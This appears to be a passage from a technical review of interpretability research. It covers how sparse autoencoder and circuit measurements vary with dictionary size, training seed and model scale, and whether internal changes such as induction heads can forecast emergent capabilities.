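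A narrow feature can also take over part of a general one, which is called absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion". Let *a* be the direction for the letter and *b* the direction for the animal, so the model's vector for "lion" contains *a* + *b*. The dictionary can rebuild this vector with two active features, or with a single "lion" feature whose direction is already *a* + *b*. Training favours the single feature because it rewards using few features at a time. The L feature then stays inactive on "lion", although the model still represents the word's first letter.

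*A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the model's vectors. Measuring splitting also requires a threshold. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a test in which a letter's feature counts as split if adding more features raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines the fraction of cases a detector finds with the fraction of its detections that are correct.

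Both effects raise the proportion of specific features to general ones in a count. They can create a trend when larger models get larger dictionaries, as in ScopeSAE. Using one dictionary size for all models doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary of the same size may cover less of a larger model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack and others that resemble features in the smaller ones. It concludes that the choice of size is subjective.

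### Curved features

Some properties may need more than one direction to represent. The months of the year, for instance, could lie around a circle, which takes up two dimensions of a model's width however many points it has. A dictionary can cover that circle with four, eight or 24 entries, each active on its own arc. Every extra entry reduces the error slightly, so training may keep adding entries for the circle instead of finding rarer features.

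Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Suppose a dictionary has *N* entries and uses $n_i$ of them for feature *i*, which is present with frequency $p_i$. The best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the error left on feature *i*. An ordinary feature needs only one entry, so a dictionary of *N* entries finds the *N* most frequent features. This is the same pattern as in the quantization model, which has the same first author.

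For curved features, suppose the error falls gradually as $n^{-\beta}$, and the frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. As with a layer's width, the best division makes one more entry worth the same for every feature that has any, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If β is smaller, the most common features take a fixed fraction of the entries, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, making the dictionary ten times as large yields 5.4 times as many features.

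A single curved feature can make counts of dictionary entries misleading. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured 3 million features, so about 97 million entries went to the curved one. A researcher counting entries would conclude that this feature took up 97% of the representation, when it might need only two dimensions.

Real dictionaries may not behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, they found that extra entries soon stopped helping, but they don't know which case is closer to real language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries partly cover a curved feature with a compact group of shared directions and partly divide it into local pieces.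 If that is typical, there is no fixed way to convert the number of entries into the number of features.

### Training the dictionary twice

A dictionary also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and text and matched each feature to its closest counterpart, counting it as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Overlap tended to be lower for larger models and larger dictionaries, so both may contribute to the gap.

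Counting only the features that recur across training runs changes which kinds of features are measured. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. Keeping only stable features would therefore make the model look more abstract. If stability also varies with model size, this filtering alone could produce a trend in abstraction.

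Individually, the unstable features mattered little to the model's predictions. But they are not just noise, because in every run they spanned much the same region of the vector space, apparently divided up differently each time. This suggests measuring how many dimensions a group of features spans instead of counting the features. Those measurements still would not be shares of the model's width, because the groups overlap. The unstable group had an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the width and the stable group about 80%, which add up to more than 100%.

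Stability depends heavily on training settings too. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many features could be active on each token in dictionaries for Pythia 70M. Across three runs, 64% of the dictionary was stable with 64 active features and 56% with 128. With 256, only 3% was stable, partly because most of the dictionary was hardly ever active.

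Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours recurred more often across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since every run would have to find a feature that was far from all others. Crowding alone ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature was active. When they rotated the second dictionary at random, which kept its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence, crowding predicted recurrence no better than chance. A count of recurring features would thus favour large families of related features over isolated ones. A predictor fitted on the 70M model worked nearly as well on Pythia 160M and 410M, so this bias may be similar across small models of one family.

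More training data helps only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less data often reconstructed the model's vectors almost as well. But in one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Extra data did not reliably reduce absorption. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens in the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8%.

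### One direction that dominates the scores

Researchers comparing two models need dictionaries of similar quality, which they usually judge by how much of the variation in a model's vectors each dictionary explains. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large values on certain tokens, such as the first one in a text. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, these values put 70–99.9% of the variation along a single direction.

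A dictionary that reconstructs that direction well gets an excellent score whatever else it misses. If the direction carries a fraction *w* of the variation, then

$$\text{error on everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1-w}$$

A dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left unexplained 33% of the variation outside the share *w*. The distortion also differs between models in the same family, since *w* was 0.934 in Pythia 160M and 0.964 in Pythia 1.4B. If both dictionaries reported an error of 0.5%, the error on the rest of the variation would be about 7.6% in the smaller model and 13.9% in the larger. The larger model would then seem to lack features that its dictionary had missed.

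The same direction distorts rankings of feature importance. Each training run rebuilds it from a different set of features, and removing any one of them does a lot of damage. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. In each of the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match. The problem appeared in three of the four Pythia models tested but in neither Gemma 2 model, so a study of the most important features in each model could compare real features at one size with artefacts at another.

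Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 4–39.5% of the top-50 features recurred without this change, and 73–99.5% recurred with it. Across whole dictionaries, 44–68% of features recurred with or without the change, so it makes the top-ranked features more consistent but leaves the dictionary as a whole dependent on the starting point.

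### Evidence that some features are stable

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the variation between dictionaries is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. In their theory, a dictionary too small for the whole set finds the most common features, and larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. They prove that a good enough dictionary will recover any feature that is sufficiently common compared with all the features it has no room for.

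One study compared dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. Of the features in a dictionary of 4,096, about 60% in one model and 66% in the other had a counterpart with a similar pattern of activity in every larger dictionary. When features were matched by direction instead, the shares were 73% and 69%. Some general features disappeared as the dictionaries grew and then came back. For example, a feature for text beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, as expected if it had split into narrower features, but recovered in the largest. Its accuracy no longer fell when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

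The two models were text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for tasks such as search. Most of the work on instability studied the vectors a language model computes for each token in its middle layers, and a passage's final vector may have a simpler structure than those. The result is good evidence that dictionaries can recover stable features, but it needs to be replicated in language models.

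Even if the theory is right, shares would depend on dictionary size. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as smaller ones but a larger number of specific ones, so the broad features' share fell even though the model stayed the same. Researchers who used larger dictionaries for larger models would see the same fall and could mistake it for a change in the models.

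### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuit searches have a similar problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their copying task with prompts made of rarer or more common tokens, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the 70M model, an average of 74% of a circuit's connections appeared under every condition. In the 1.4B model, the average was 27%. This result alone would suggest that larger models develop specialized circuits for rare and common words.

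To test whether the connections found for only one frequency group were specialized, the researchers added them to the core that all groups shared and measured accuracy. Specialized connections should have helped mainly their own group, but these helped the other groups 81% as much as their own in the 70M model and 97% as much in the 1.4B model. The evidence that the circuits worked differently therefore grew weaker in larger models, even though the circuits looked more specialized.

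Repeating the search within one frequency group gave different circuits too. In the 70M model, 68–73% of connections recurred in all three attempts, compared with 21–27% in the 1.4B model. Larger models probably have more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

The method can detect real specialization. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, connections found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

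The result also depends on whether a study tests individual connections or whole components. Some studies select particular connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components intact. For the shared core, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 points in the 1.4B model. A study that tested a circuit this way but counted only the selected connections would underestimate the circuit's size, especially in the larger model.

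A circuit's size also depends on how much damage the search allows when it removes a connection. The researchers chose this threshold separately for each model, and moving it one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. They reported that the circuit's share of connections fell from 30.9% in the 70M model to 2.8% in the 1.4B model, which is just large enough a drop to exceed that uncertainty. If the first figure were three times too high and the second three times too low, the share would still fall from about 10% to 8%. The difference between the 160M model (12.3%) and the 410M model (4.4%) is within that uncertainty.

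### What else changes with model size

Even perfect measurements could give misleading comparisons, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Tokenizers differ between model families, so a feature for a single token may represent a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. Architecture and the amount of training data per parameter can vary even within a family, as they do in Pythia.

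Differences between model sizes may also be due to chance, because most studies examine only one trained model at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of chance by training nine more versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The new versions used the same text and settings but different starting weights and data order.

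Average accuracy was similar across versions of the same model, except for two 410M models whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two versions of the same model typically scored about 0.5. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore get different questions right, and could also differ internally.

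Differences in random seed can hide or imitate a small shift. If a function's share of capacity varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between two single models would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, large enough to hide a real shift of 2 points. Averaging ten runs at each model size would reduce that to about 0.7 points.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied previous-token heads in nine of these versions at each of four model sizes. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every model, but their position in the network varied more. Larger models developed them earlier and reached higher peaks of attention to the previous token. However, Trott tracked the strongest head in each model, and the 410M model has 384 heads while the 70M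 model has 48. The strongest of 384 heads would tend to score higher than the strongest of 48 even if heads in both models were equally specialized on average.

Trott also points out that "the same circuit" can mean components with the same function, position, timing during training, connections to other components, or arrangement in the weights. A claim about the share of capacity devoted to a function requires matching components by function. Attention patterns alone can't establish that match, because a head may attend to the previous token without affecting the prediction.

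### A comparison that could support a claim about shares

A sound comparison would start with one family of models that share a tokenizer, training text and basic shape. Researchers can't match both the amount of data and the loss at once, because a larger model usually reaches a given loss after less text. They would have to compare the models at equal amounts of text, again at equal loss, and preferably a third time at equal tokens per parameter. A shift that appeared in all three comparisons would be hard to attribute to the amount of data or to general competence.

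Researchers would need to train several models at each size, and run several dictionaries or circuit searches on each model, to compare the shift with the variation between training runs and between analyses. They would also have to decide in advance what total to use when calculating each function's share. The number of possible connections is a poor choice because it grows so quickly with model size that almost any circuit's share falls. The number of heads is better only if head width stays constant. Counting parameters or dimensions avoids both problems, though the two counts can still give different results.

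The causal test should remove components until the function fails by a set amount, and check that other functions survive. It should also try removing everything except the components the researchers counted. The standard of failure should be the same at every model size.

Two controls would show whether the method itself creates a trend. The first is to apply the method to a null model, such as an untrained network of each size. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialized GPT-2, very few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The second is to measure a function whose size is known. Researchers could add random strings containing a known number of bits to the training data, double that number for a second set of models, and check whether the measured amount also doubles.

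None of the studies covered so far meets all these conditions. Four come closest, in different ways:

| Study | Models | Training runs per size | What it measured | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 1 | Share of connections in a circuit | Yes |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | 1 | Number of components in a circuit | Yes |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 1 | Heads with a detectable effect | Yes |
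| Trott | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 9 | Attention of the strongest head | No |

The study by Bayat Makou and colleagues has the strongest method, with random circuits as a null and the two-rule models as a positive control. It lacks repeated training runs, but the PolyPythias provide them for three of the five model sizes in the study. Repeating the circuit search on those models would show whether the fall in share is larger than the variation between runs.

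Researchers could also use the saved snapshots to compare models at roughly the same number of training tokens per parameter. The finished 410M model was trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, a ratio the 160M model reached after about 56,000 of its 143,000 training steps and the 70M model after about 24,000. The match would be imperfect because the smaller models were still partway through the gradual lowering of their learning rates at those steps, while the finished 410M model had completed it.

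## Whether internal shifts predict new capabilities

Suppose researchers met all those conditions and showed that a function takes up a larger share of larger models. The shift could relate to a new ability in three ways. It could accompany the ability, so that models with one also have the other. It could cause the ability, so that making the change in a model produces the ability and undoing the change removes it. Or it could allow a forecast, so that researchers who have measured only small models can predict what a larger one will do before training it.

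Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An internal change that causes an ability can't help forecast it if both appear at the same moment, but a side effect that reliably appears earlier could be a good basis for a forecast. Some things that researchers can detect inside a model don't influence its output at all. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which covered one suite of models across sizes and training, found that internal directions became readable long before changing them affected behaviour. At most sizes and points in training, changing them had no effect.

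### Induction heads and in-context learning

The strongest case for a link comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, formed during the same period. One-layer models cannot form the usual induction circuit, which needs heads in two layers, and they never gained much in-context learning.

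The shared timing shows only that the two changes occur together. Something else could have changed in the same window, especially since most of the models saw the same text in the same order. Two interventions provide better evidence. In the first, the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which lets a single layer perform the circuit's function. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

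The second intervention removed heads from small trained models. In models with attention but no MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but the researchers thought the evidence only suggested that they were the main mechanism.

They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence for those models as medium and correlational. Larger models have room for other heads that combine information across layers, and those heads might form during the same period of training. Yin and Steinhardt later found that, in larger models, ablating function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, which supports a mixed answer.

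This case offers little support for forecasting from one model size to another. After the transition, the difference in loss was about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predicted tokens better everywhere in a text, but most of that advantage came within the first ten tokens. Models of every size with at least two layers go through this transition during training, so it does not mark a size at which a new ability appears.

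### Heads that change while the ability remains

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Yongzhong Xu looked for induction heads in training snapshots of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The models had at least three strong induction heads after about 6, 23 and 20 billion tokens respectively. Many heads later became attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Sinks made up half of all heads after 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, 11 and 21 times as many tokens as the induction heads took to appear.

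In OLMo, the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring snapshots. Xu did not test whether any ability appeared at the same time, but induction was already in place, so this shift, the largest change in what the heads were doing, did not produce it.

The induction circuit also kept changing. The heads that first passed Xu's test overlapped by only about a third with those that passed it at the end of training. When the circuit had just formed in Pythia 1B, removing a group of early induction heads lowered accuracy on a copying task by 10 percentage points. By the end of training, those heads had become sinks, and removing them made no difference. In OLMoE, two early induction heads instead began to detect repeated tokens, an earlier step in the same computation. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3 points, although it no longer counted as an induction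 head.

A model can therefore keep an ability while replacing many of the attention heads behind it, and a head can still be part of the circuit after it is no longer counted. Xu had only one training run of each model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance.

### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Forecasting matters most if abilities appear without warning at some model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Accuracy on a task that needs such an ability stays at chance level up to some scale, then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples.

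Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come from researchers' choice of metric. A score that requires every token to be right, as in exact recitation, can make steady progress look sudden. If accuracy on each of ten tokens rises from 50% to 80% to 95% over three model sizes, and errors are independent, the score on whole answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his colleagues showed this with addition, where larger models got more and more of the digits right before they got whole sums right.

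Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine rather than artefacts and encouraged researchers to look for them inside models, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, still jump under the gentler metrics. It also questions the rule for identifying jumps, since four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold despite the abrupt last step.

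### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, related models' abilities to their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

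On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school maths problems and broad exams in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. The exams showed the same pattern when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer, since both affect the loss.

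Measuring how a model divides its capacity could help forecast abilities that its loss does not determine. For other abilities, the loss curve would be enough. Models with equal loss on ordinary text differed on Huang and colleagues' rare task and in Jelassi and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge. Du and colleagues' experiments were less likely to reveal such differences, because they kept the training text and architecture fixed and tested skills that the text probably covers well.

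### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

A jump can also appear because researchers usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

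As models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose that 30% of runs learn a skill at one size and 60% at the next, and that successful runs score 90% while the others score zero. The average score then rises from 27% to 54%. Someone who trains a single model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing a jump from 0 to 90% and a 12% chance of seeing the larger model do worse.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the hardest token of each answer, so it was not an artefact of the metric. There was also a minimum capacity, as no model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, with fewer than two heads per layer. Above that minimum, some runs succeeded at sizes where the typical run still failed. A single series of models can therefore show a jump well above the smallest size that can learn the skill.

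Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each from 80 random starting points. When multiple-choice exam questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around that level or higher. The experiment mostly tests whether a model learns the answer format, and because it starts from trained models, it shows less about how abilities arise during ordinary training.

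### Attention patterns that bring out an ability

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind random differences in whether and when models learn a capability. They used ten versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten versions of each of the two largest models learned the task, while some versions of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the time varied between versions of the same model.

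To test whether changes in attention patterns caused the improvement, researchers took the last snapshot of a model before it first gave the right answer and forced some of its attention heads to use the next snapshot's patterns. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. On the number task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, as in the induction circuit.

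This is better causal evidence than an ablation because the experiment adds the ability instead of destroying it. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably somewhat overstates the result. Neighbouring snapshots are also very similar, so the experiment shows that attention was the last missing part when the rest of the model was nearly ready.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. When they biased attention towards the right three bits, the models learned almost immediately. Adding heads made learning more efficient, while widening each head stopped helping much beyond a certain point. So the number of heads affects how readily a model acquires an ability, and none of these effects requires a change in the share of heads that any function uses.

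### Forecasts from smaller and partly trained models

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that predicting a model's abilities without training it is probably impossible. Researchers' forecasts have had partial success, and most use behaviour instead of internal measurements.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize. They gave models 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. If a smaller model had memorized a passage, the forecast was that the largest one would too. Precision is the fraction of these forecasts that were right, and recall is the fraction of the largest model's memorized passages that the forecasts included. They also made forecasts from unfinished versions of the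 largest model:

| Model used for the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 96% | 20% |
| Pythia 410M | 94% | 40% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 93% | 55% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88% | 80% |
| Pythia 12B, 16% of the way through training | 92% | 50% |
| Pythia 12B, 86% of the way through training | 94% | 92% |

The high precision means that the largest model memorized nearly everything the smaller ones had, and more. But a developer who wants to keep private data out of a model needs high recall, and a model a tenth of the size missed almost half of the passages the largest one memorized. Recall rose above 90% only once most of the training was complete.

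Dividing precision by recall also shows that the 12B model memorized about 4.9 times as many passages as the 70M model, although it has about 600 times as many non-embedding parameters. As in the GPT-Neo models, memorization grew much more slowly than model size.

Forecasting an ability that no small model has yet is harder, because every score is at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by training small models further on examples of the task. This finetuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They described the loss at which the ability appears, $L^{*}$, as a function of the number of finetuning examples *n*:

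$$L^{*}(n) = a(\log n)^{\gamma} + b$$

The parameters *a*, *b* and γ were fitted to finetuned models, and the fit was then extrapolated down to the handful of examples an ordinary prompt can hold. This gives a forecast of the loss at which models will manage the task without finetuning.

Researchers used only snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model to forecast the loss thresholds that 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had crossed. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true values. They then removed the most advanced snapshots to test how early the method worked. The method could forecast the threshold for broad exams from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. For school maths the factor was 3.9, but for commonsense questions and grammar judgements it was only about 2.

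The researchers ran these tests on abilities whose thresholds they could already observe, and they compared different formulas on the same four tasks, so predictions for a new task might be less accurate. They also made one forecast, that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check it because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

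Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up an internal change that a larger model would undergo anyway, which would connect the forecast to a shift inside the model. Or it might bring out an ability that the small model already has. In that case, some of the small model's capacity would already have been devoted to the skill, even though its test scores didn't show it.

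### Forecasts from inside the model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used an internal measurement to forecast a capability and scored the forecasts. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a first-layer head starting to attend to the previous token, the first step of the induction circuit.

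The alarm typically came 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Its timing ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and ten with a different language. The ability appeared within the forecast 300-step interval in 19 of them.

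The rule failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. Howe trained ten models on this language, none of which could learn to copy, and the rule gave a false positive for all ten. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false positives. The internal change alone was not specific enough to predict copying, because the model could use the same head for something else.

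Changing the learning rate or batch size also more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The ratio of their times was steadier, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. Howe's revised forecast, an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, was correct in all five runs of a further test. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 runs, so the forecast is useful mainly when the training settings change.

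Xu's snapshots contain another early signal, the effective number of dimensions over which a head's output varies. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion training tokens, before clear induction appeared somewhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. But it also rises in heads that become sinks, so it can be used to detect that a head is specializing, but not to predict which function the head will take on.

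Both signals forecast a later point in the same training run, and neither uses small models to forecast what a larger one will do. Howe points out that most abilities have no known precursor to monitor. The theories of capacity suggest one way to forecast across model sizes, since they imply that a model needs a certain width before it learns a rare task. Applying this to a real ability would require knowing how often the ability is needed in the training text and how much each of its features helps, and nobody has measured these for a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds that no theory identifies which tasks a model can master by growing and which need a different internal structure.

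Current forecasts of AI capabilities therefore rest on task performance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Extending the trend gives an estimate of the length of tasks that future models can complete, but no warning of a particular ability that every current model lacks. A reliable internal precursor would be most useful for predicting such abilities.
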